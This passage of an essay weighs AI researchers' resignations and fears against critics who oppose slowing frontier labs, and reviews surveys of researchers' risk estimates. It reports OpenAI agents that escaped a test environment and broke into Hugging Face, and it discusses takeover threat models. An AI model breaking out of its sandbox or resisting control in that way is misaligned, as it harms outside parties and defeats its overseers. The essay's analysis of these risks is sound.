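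An engineer on a large training run also makes a small contribution to a joint project. But the crews meant to destroy a city, and nobody at a frontier lab means to cause a catastrophe. The engineers knowingly help impose a risk on billions of people who have not agreed to it. Whether they are complicit in a wrong therefore depends on whether imposing that risk is wrong, which depends on how large it is and what the public gets in return. On this argument, an engineer who honestly thinks the risk is tiny has little to answer for, but Hubinger's colleagues in pretraining have a great deal to answer for if they share his estimate.

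Safety researchers, by contrast, are trying to reduce the risk, but they may still help the company in ways they do not intend, for example by reassuring the public. The essay *Anthropic and Dario’s dream* makes this complaint about Anthropic as a whole. It describes the company as honest and well-meaning but without a promising plan, and says that Anthropic's story of careful building works against other people's efforts on AI safety.

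The other moral argument concerns integrity. The standard example comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, who in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973) imagines George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. George's wife sees nothing especially wrong with the work.

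If only consequences matter, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought each person has a special responsibility for their own actions, beyond their responsibility for what they fail to prevent others from doing. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. Telling him to drop it because somebody else is keener treats him as a channel for other people's plans. Williams said this would attack his integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and their deepest convictions.

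Critics reply that George is protecting his own moral purity while other people bear the consequences. That would be a fair criticism if he cared mainly about his purity, but he objects to the weapons themselves. Still, his refusal leaves others worse off, and the harm grows with the stakes. If George could prevent a massacre by taking the job, far fewer people would admire him for refusing.

Coxon's old job resembles the one George was offered, since pretraining advances what he fears and another researcher would probably take over the work. One large difference is that George thinks the weapons are bad in themselves, whereas many worried AI researchers think AI could do enormous good if people developed it carefully. They object to the speed of development, or to private companies making the decisions. Someone with that view can work at a lab without betraying their beliefs, as long as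 their work, or what they say while doing it, encourages more care. Integrity is a stronger reason to leave for someone who believes that no company should do this work at all but helps one do it.

### Carlsmith's case for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years studying AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, fears the outcome but went to work at Anthropic in late 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the fullest defence of such a choice. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He writes that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He doesn't think any developer has an adequate plan. The best plan he knows of amounts to getting lucky, or getting weaker AIs to solve the problem in time.

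Carlsmith thinks that in a wiser world no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with today's knowledge, and that medical and economic benefits do not justify the risk. The only viable justification, in his view, is that someone else may build it anyway. He supports a well-designed global ban until the science is much better. But he doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should shut down on its own, let alone that people worried about safety shouldn't work there.

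Carlsmith's positive case is that a frontier lab can do some things better than outsiders can. It can study the most capable models and publish the results, show the public frightening model behaviour, set an example for the industry and argue credibly for regulation or a pause. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do these things when they would badly damage its business.

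Carlsmith then separates the lab's effect from the employee's. He says that a person who joins an institution by default strengthens whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one usually does harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. His job was to help write the document that sets out Claude's character and values, and he thought it suited him unusually well. He admits that this work may matter less than it seems, because the worst danger probably comes from AIs that disobey their instructions, however well written.

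Carlsmith answers people who would prioritise restraining the labs from outside by saying that a pause only provides time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. But he calls it a real concern that safety researchers are crowding into one company, where they may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise it, and says he is mostly just accepting this downside.

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his own work there. He says he would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave, and he tried to arrange his finances so that he could afford to. He still accepted equity, and a reader objected that people who judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if they decide it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but kept the equity for the time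 being, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and family.

This is a better argument than "someone else would do it", because it depends on the particular job and what the person can accomplish in it. It supports an alignment researcher's decision to stay much more strongly than a pretraining researcher's. The argument is weakest on the question of when to leave. Carlsmith says he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake, and that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race unilaterally. But he names no test result or event that would show it was time for Anthropic to drop out, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so. A researcher who has no such criterion, and whose colleagues have also decided to stay, could easily keep postponing the decision.

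Carlsmith does not sound reassured by his own reasoning. He writes that designing the character of increasingly superhuman agents "is not a game humanity is ready to play."

### The claim that nobody should build it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit where Hubinger once worked, reject the idea that a careful builder is better than a careless one. Their conclusion is the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares also argued for stopping superintelligence in "The AI Doomers," an episode of the podcast *The Last Invention*.

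Like Clark, they start from the premise that developers grow AI systems more than design them, and that training can leave a system with goals nobody intended. They compare training to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, though people later invented sweeteners with no energy in them. They argue that a superintelligence with slightly strange goals would have little use for humans and would need the resources humans depend on. It could also defeat any attempt to stop it, so its makers could not learn from the first failure and try again.

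If that is right, it doesn't matter who wins the race, and "better us than them" is no reason to join it. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not think one lab's exit would save anyone. They want an international ban, with inspectors monitoring any computing cluster more powerful than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

Their disagreement with Carlsmith turns largely on how likely disaster is. If superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, a careful lab would cause the same disaster as a careless one. If the chance is nearer Hubinger's figure, a lab's methods might decide the outcome, and good people inside it could help a great deal. So a researcher deciding whether to leave has to judge how much difference careful work makes, as well as consult their conscience. But even at 10%, a company would be taking a risk with everyone's lives that no regulator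 would accept from an airline, and Carlsmith, who stays, agrees that no company should be in a position to take it.

### What leaving changes

The usual objection to resigning is that it leaves fewer worried people inside the lab. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, grants that Coxon drew attention to the issue but asks whether he would have done more good by working on safety from within. The objection is strong against someone like Leike, who led a safety team, but weaker against Coxon, a pretraining researcher four months into the job. His exit took away some capabilities work and very little influence over safety. If Marks is right that senior staff are the most worried, Anthropic still has worried people inside it, and its difficulty is that they keep building AI.

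Another criticism is that Coxon raised the alarm without saying what to do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted documents, examples of ignored warnings and proposals that regulators could act on. She quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed nothing that wasn't already public. This is true, and consistent with Coxon telling Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He objects to the race, and leaked emails would not prove or refute that objection.

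He had raised the possibility of a temporary ban as a remedy, but he didn't say who should impose it, how long it should last or what would end it. His appeal to other researchers was less drastic than his own choice. He asked whether they should keep their heads down "or take this moment to call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

Coxon certainly got attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his first post had 169 million views by 13 September, while Leike's had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about 1 million. Within two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban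 superintelligence, although paddo notes that he was already drafting one.

Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of this. Most Americans had turned against new data centres that year, and a claim can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. paddo credits the replies instead, arguing that Hubinger and his colleagues turned one man's claim into a disclosure. If so, the resignation worked partly because other worried people had stayed and could speak as current employees with senior jobs, which Coxon no longer could.

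The effect on the labs is much harder to see. On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But his essay the day before had ruled out halting training, and paddo concluded that the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That may be too harsh, since Anthropic delayed its next model in November. But no public evidence ties the delay to Coxon, and the labs' leaders were already moving towards a slowdown before he resigned, as the July statement and Pachocki's essay show.

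The earlier record also gives little encouragement to researchers who hope to stop a project by leaving it. Rotblat's superiors asked him not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and the United States tested the bomb seven months later. He gained influence afterwards through the Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament, with which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. OpenAI disbanded Leike's team as he left. The departures of 2024 did help bring about one definite change, when OpenAI released former staff from agreements not to criticise it.

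The departures that changed the industry most were probably those of Amodei, Clark and their colleagues, who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 because they wanted a more safety-minded company. They founded Anthropic, which became OpenAI's chief rival.

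## The view that researchers' fear should not set the pace

Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay quickly drew replies from people who thought neither should affect how fast the labs move. Some, including the president of the United States and the head of the world's most valuable company, believe that the fear is mistaken and that slowing down would do harm. Others, among them some of the AI industry's harshest critics, suspect that companies advertise their fear because doing so is profitable.

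### Huang, Trump and Sacks

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, reporters in Ireland asked President Donald Trump about a slowdown. According to *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said that "we can put guardrails" but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins".

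Trump went further on social media the next day. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX" and describing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

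Trump gave no reason to think the models are safe. But his point about China is a real argument, and Amodei takes it seriously too. They disagree about whether the danger from AI itself is great enough to weigh against the danger of losing the lead.

Later that day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the president on speakerphone and told him "you saw through all of that", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*. But Huang's position is milder than Trump's. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that he praised Coxon's courage and said organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. He objected to the idea that companies have to choose between speed and safety.

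In San Francisco the following day, Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He added that companies should wait to release a product until they know it is safe. He also said that a company that felt it was losing control should pause, according to *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026), a Chinese news article on the dispute. So Huang accepts that a company may slow down because its own people are worried, but he rejects outside rules that would force it to. "We don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations," he said, arguing that market forces are already at work.

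Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that people won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions, so a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. Labs also face "significant liability" for harm, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Zuckerberg concluded that each lab has the incentive and the ability to train at a safe pace without coordinating with anyone. He thought labs should spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

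This is a good argument about misbehaviour that customers can see, but it is weaker when the misbehaviour harms someone else. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and Hugging Face was not their customer. Customers also have little chance to punish a lab for misbehaviour by a model it uses only internally, and the July signers expect recursive self-improvement to happen in internal use.

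David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He said that since they are the frontier, they can simply agree not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to what they wanted in return. Amodei wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that rivals could coordinate on safety, and Sacks said this would let them "form a cartel". He also opposed a government approval process for models and questioned whether the evaluator METR is independent.

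Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a defective product that harms them. In a post that Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes with approval, he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous lawsuits. He wrote that after the Hugging Face break-in, it was "simply good business" to trade some power for reliability. The European Union is also relying more on liability. Constantin notes that from 9 December its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims need not prove the maker was negligent.

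Sacks is right that a lab can slow its own work without a new law, and Anthropic did so in November. Altman made a similar point at a conference, saying that a safety commitment shouldn't depend on others behaving responsibly. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. The botnet attack that Amodei fears could bankrupt a lab, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Sacks's advice also has a legal problem. Antitrust law restricts deals like an agreement between competitors to hold back a product, so the companies have some reason to ask for permission first.

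### Sunstein and the risks on both sides

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general case against letting fear decide. He was writing about the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires regulators to restrict an activity that might cause serious harm, even without proof that it will.

Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle, if applied consistently, would forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Keeping a new drug off the market for more testing protects some patients from side effects, but others may die of the disease in the meantime. A ban on genetically modified crops might prevent ecological damage but leave some people hungrier.

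Sunstein argues that people still find the principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. They judge a danger more likely when they can easily recall or imagine an example. When an outcome is terrible enough, they focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how probable it is. They also mind losing what they have more than missing a benefit they never had. People treat each other's alarm as evidence, so a fear can spread through a group without anyone learning anything new. Sunstein therefore trusts public fear less than Slovic does. He thinks much of the gap between laypeople and experts comes from laypeople's mistakes about the facts, and less of it from their having better values.

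An engineer at a frontier lab who has read a dozen stories about AI takeover may find it much easier to picture a takeover in detail than to picture the patient who will die in 2031 because a treatment arrived a year late. Colleagues who share offices, friends and reading lists may also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

But Sunstein's argument gives no special support to speed. Trump's case for racing is itself an appeal to precaution. He treats a frightening outcome, Chinese victory in AI, as reason enough to reject a slowdown, without saying how likely that outcome is or how much a delay of a few months would raise the risk. Someone applying Sunstein's argument consistently would ask Trump for the same comparison of risks that they would ask of Amodei.

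Sunstein does defend a narrower form of precaution, an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can put a sound probability on it. Regulators may then reasonably guard against the worst case, provided they weigh the losses that precaution would cause and don't create a comparable danger. A six-week delay to one training run meets those conditions more easily than an indefinite halt in democratic countries alone, which might leave authoritarian countries to build the most powerful systems.

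### AI as a normal technology

Sunstein's argument leaves open how dangerous AI is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, tried to answer that question in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is usually the slowest. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and banks also move slowly, since their mistakes are expensive and regulators watch them. Even if a model improves quickly in the laboratory, Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects on society to arrive slowly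 enough for people to adjust.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misaligned AI. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells a powerful AI to make paperclips and it takes over the world to get the materials. They reply that a system this reckless would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They do not think anyone can calculate the probability of extinction, because there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to derive it from. So they would not base policy on such estimates, which would include Hubinger's.

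Given this uncertainty, they favour policies that build resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, whoever causes them. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because that would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those developers not failing.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their view, bringing it closer to the researchers' own. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with people on the other side of the debate, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes self-improving AI running out of control. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that sufficiently strong AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that a secret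 intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad.

The normal-technology argument depends most on AI being adopted slowly, and the events of 2026 test that assumption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, before any hospital or bank had decided whether to trust them. Recursive self-improvement also requires adoption only by the lab itself, and labs adopt their own models eagerly. The argument is still a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy in a year, and the break-in strengthens the case for resilience, since better-defended computers would help whatever the labs do. But the argument is much less reassuring about what happens inside a lab, which is what most worries the researchers who want to slow down.

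### Fear as a sales pitch

Other critics care more about who profits from the fear than about whether it is accurate. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled on X that in 2019 Amodei had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release openly. "Everyone should make fun of them now," he wrote, as Slashdot reports. OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, withheld the full version of the text generator in February 2019 and released it that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

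A false alarm is a fair reason to trust a forecaster less. But GPT-2 could only write text, so a mistaken warning about it is weak evidence about agents that have already broken into another company's systems.

母 lists four objections from Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008. He argues that language models are not real AI, so there is nothing to slow down. Competitors are catching up fast, and a slowdown would help the companies already in front. Companies also need hype before they sell shares to the public, and saying "we are so powerful that we might be dangerous" creates it. Finally, talk of pacing gives companies an excuse for growth that is slowing anyway, as the share offerings seem to be slipping.

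The first objection depends on the definition of intelligence, but a network of hijacked computers would do the same damage whether or not anyone called the software running it intelligent.

The second is about a moat, the business term for whatever protects a company from its rivals. Testing, outside evaluators and an approval process would cost money. A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay, but a small one may not be able to. Rules could be even harder on developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, because they can't withdraw a model once other people have copied it. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) linked to the elections and the growing threat from open-source AI.

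Some of the industry's proposals would give the leading companies considerable influence. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body that industry would probably have to fund. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has suggested that competitors get a week or two to review one another's new models. Huamani reports that Musk thinks rivals have an incentive to keep each other honest. They would also have a reason to find fault with a product that threatens their own.

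Industries do sometimes ask for regulation, contrary to what Trump implied. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that they often seek it and shape it for their own benefit. In 2009 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Smaller rivals complained that limits on new products and advertising would lock in Marlboro's lead. They may have been right about the company's motive, but cigarettes cause cancer whatever that motive was.

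Burry's point about timing is harder to settle from the dates alone. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of everything happening in safety, so at least one offering was delayed. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised a record sum, two months after its chief executive had warned that AI might soon be able to take over the internet. It announced the delay to its next model eleven days after the offering. A cynic could say that Anthropic waited until it had the money, but a company that cared only about its share price would hardly have delayed its next product so soon after listing. Slower development might also improve Anthropic's finances by reducing what it spends on computing, although the company had agreed to computing deals worth $517 billion over the previous eleven months.

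If the fear were a marketing tactic, executives would sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reported the opposite, and several colleagues who still work at the labs agreed with him. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". But Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, so he would not profit from a campaign to raise their value. That is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right, since people have made greater sacrifices for false beliefs.

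The fear also seems to have hurt some investors in the short run. American technology shares fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay because traders worried that spending on AI would slow, and Nvidia lost 3.4%. Marketing does not explain why pretraining engineers and alignment researchers would say the same things to each other, though some executives may well exaggerate for effect or have noticed that frightening products sound impressive.

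### Talk of extinction and present harms

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her in 2020, thinks AI companies encourage fears of extinction "to avoid discussing actual harms, like autonomous weapons", according to a Wired article quoted on Slashdot. She has made similar arguments for years with the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues who had written an earlier paper on language models with them replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

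Bender and Hanna develop the argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They see promises that AI will save the world and warnings that it will end it as two versions of the same sales pitch, since both present the technology as immensely powerful and almost impossible to stop. Describing a chatbot as an emerging mind also makes it easier to forget the company that built it. When software wrongly denies someone medical care or leads the police to arrest the wrong person, Bender and Hanna want the law to hold the company that sold it and the institution that chose to use it responsible now.

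Their point about responsibility applies to the July break-in too. Saying that OpenAI's models "escaped" leaves out that OpenAI's staff trained them, built the test environment and decided how closely to watch it. But the line between present and future harm is less clear than it was in 2023, because agents acting outside their instructions have now harmed a real company.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation, which already worried people more than catastrophe did.

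That is good evidence about readers but weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money and may well drop one bill to work on another. Still, the two sets of worries do not generally conflict. Evaluators with access to a lab could look for discrimination as well as deception, and Clark's proposal that labs publish data on jobs and users' mental health addresses harms that do not depend on superintelligence.

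### The objection from China

Chinese officials suspect a national motive behind American calls for a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier*, a TechRadar article with the same title as the July statement, reports that the Chinese government described the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and help nobody.

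Amodei gave them some reason for suspicion. In his essay calling for pacing, he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. His plan starts with coordination among democracies and brings in authoritarian governments only later. From Beijing, this could look like a proposal to slow down while America is ahead, on terms its companies and allies have already agreed on.

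Trump sees the same proposal as a gift to China. Which of them has the better case depends on the terms of the slowdown. If American labs slowed down alone, Chinese labs would have time to catch up. If every country slowed down equally, or if the United States also kept advanced chips out of China, the American lead might become permanent. The Chinese government has an interest in rejecting any arrangement that leaves it second, and the American government has an interest in staying first.

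The Chinese objection is therefore mostly about the terms. Guo complained of damage to global governance, which isn't a rejection of governance. A plan that involved China from the beginning and applied the same limits and inspections to everyone would answer much of the objection, but it would be harder to negotiate than a plan among allies.

### If the fear is sincere

Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Nvidia has profited more than any other company from data centre construction, so its customers' plans to slow down are bad for Huang. Zuckerberg is competing with the labs that want to pace themselves. Basu writes that Trump has come to see the AI boom as his own achievement. LeCun has founded a company to pursue a different kind of AI, and Burry disclosed bets against Nvidia in 2025. A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's evidence more carefully, but it doesn't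 refute their claims. This applies to Huang's confidence as much as to Amodei's alarm.

Even if the researchers mean every word, their campaign can produce a bad rule. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in 1983 with the example of American laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal liquor while the stores were shut. The Baptists' sincerity made the laws easier to pass without reducing the bootleggers' profits. In the same way, frightened alignment researchers could help executives obtain an approval process that keeps out competitors, without wanting or even noticing that result.

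The remedy is to examine each proposal separately. A delay by Anthropic alone does not harm its competitors. An antitrust exemption limited to sharing safety incidents is less dangerous than one that lets companies agree on release dates. Evaluators whom the labs choose and pay deserve more suspicion than evaluators who answer to someone else, and Sacks's question about METR is reasonable to ask of any evaluator.

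The researchers' sincerity also does not weaken Sunstein's objection, because a person who sincerely fears one danger can overlook another. Those who want a slowdown still have to show that it would remove more risk than it adds.

### Whose fear should count

Even if researchers' fear is accurate, it doesn't give them the right to decide for everyone else. The philosopher David Estlund calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy, because someone may know better than other people without having authority over them. The labs employ a few thousand researchers, most of them well paid and many living around San Francisco, and nobody elected them. A rule that slowed AI worldwide would affect patients waiting for treatments, workers who fear for their jobs and countries that have no frontier lab.

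The American public appears to share the researchers' unease about speed. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. These results put Coxon closer to public opinion than Huang and Trump are, and make it hard to present the researchers as a nervous elite imposing its feelings on a public that wants to go faster.

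However, the poll offers only limited support for campaigners. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because they worry about their job, their children or a nearby data centre, not extinction. That answer doesn't show which policy they would accept or what they would give up for it. The poll came out a month after Coxon's posts, so public concern may partly echo the researchers' own and may not be independent evidence that they are right. The poll also covered only American adults, who make up about 3% of the world's population.

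Polls don't determine policy either. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and as the elected president he has a much better claim to set national rules than any researcher has. His critics can reply that voters did not choose him for his views on recursive self-improvement and that most Americans now disagree with him about the pace. Those objections are a reason for Congress to debate the question and for candidates to campaign on it, but they don't transfer his authority to Anthropic's staff.

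But the same objection applies to going fast. When a lab starts a large training run, a small group of unelected people imposes a risk on everyone else, also without a vote. Altman has said that the public is right to fear both losing control of AI and having a few powerful companies impose their views on the world. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed deliberate pacing but wrote that it "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needs broad representation from different countries and fields, including universities. Microsoft is not neutral, since it would like a say in these decisions, but his point applies to the present pace as much as to a slower one.

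Researchers can fairly claim a hearing, because they have seen unreleased models and test results the public has not. A society deciding how fast to develop AI would be foolish to ignore them. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam has no authority to evacuate the valley, but the people living there would want to know about the crack before deciding whether to stay. They would also want to see the measurements, since the crack is the reason the engineer's fear matters to them.

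A lab can delay its own model without a public mandate, just as a carmaker can postpone a new car. But a rule that binds the lab's competitors does need one, and so would an international agreement.

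## How well researchers' unease tracks real danger

Nobody can measure the risk of the worst outcomes that AI researchers fear, or even do a calculation like the one available to physicists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Outsiders therefore often have to decide how much weight to give the fear itself. A researcher's worry is evidence that a system is dangerous only if researchers worry more about dangerous systems than about safe ones.

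### What researchers tell surveys

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers who answered a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of progress would make them most hopeful, and about 35% chose a slower rate while about 38% chose a faster one. The two questions are too different to measure a change precisely. The answers also show which policy researchers want, and someone can want a slowdown for many reasons besides fear of catastrophe.

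Few researchers mention extinction when they describe their worries in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey run from University College London in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysed replies came from about 4% of those emailed. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

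When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, such as human extinction, and another 4% named alignment or control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Only 1.6% named the speed of development. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

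O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers are much less preoccupied with extinction than the public debate suggests. That seems fair for 2024, but the survey asked each respondent for only one worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and regards AI fraud as certain could honestly answer "fraud". Respondents also answered two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees the group's earlier answers. The 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, just ahead of the centralisation of power. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth when specialists rated how severe each risk was. One possible reason is that people worry more about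 vivid risks outside their own field.

The best-known extinction figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

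A second group was asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the first group's, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

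Wording made an even bigger difference to dates. Grace's team asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116, respectively. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents came up with their estimates on the spot. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it keeps asking in several ways because it knows the answers shift.

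Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the published risk figures are too high.

Estimates from individual researchers are even harder to compare. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the three men were estimating different things.

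Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that such percentages have no data behind them. That is correct about where the numbers come from, but they are still useful for showing how strongly someone believes something, since a person who says 10% ought to behave differently from a person who says 0.01%. Shendruk's article also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", so even the time limit can be misreported within a week.

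### How good their forecasts have been

Enough time has passed to check some of AI researchers' predictions. A 2016 AI Impacts survey asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers after ChatGPT appeared and judged them about right.

Researchers' forecasts have been less accurate since then. Todd, a writer on AI and careers, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that in December 2024, more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, which its AI agents had found. Todd also compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people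 with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast was that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

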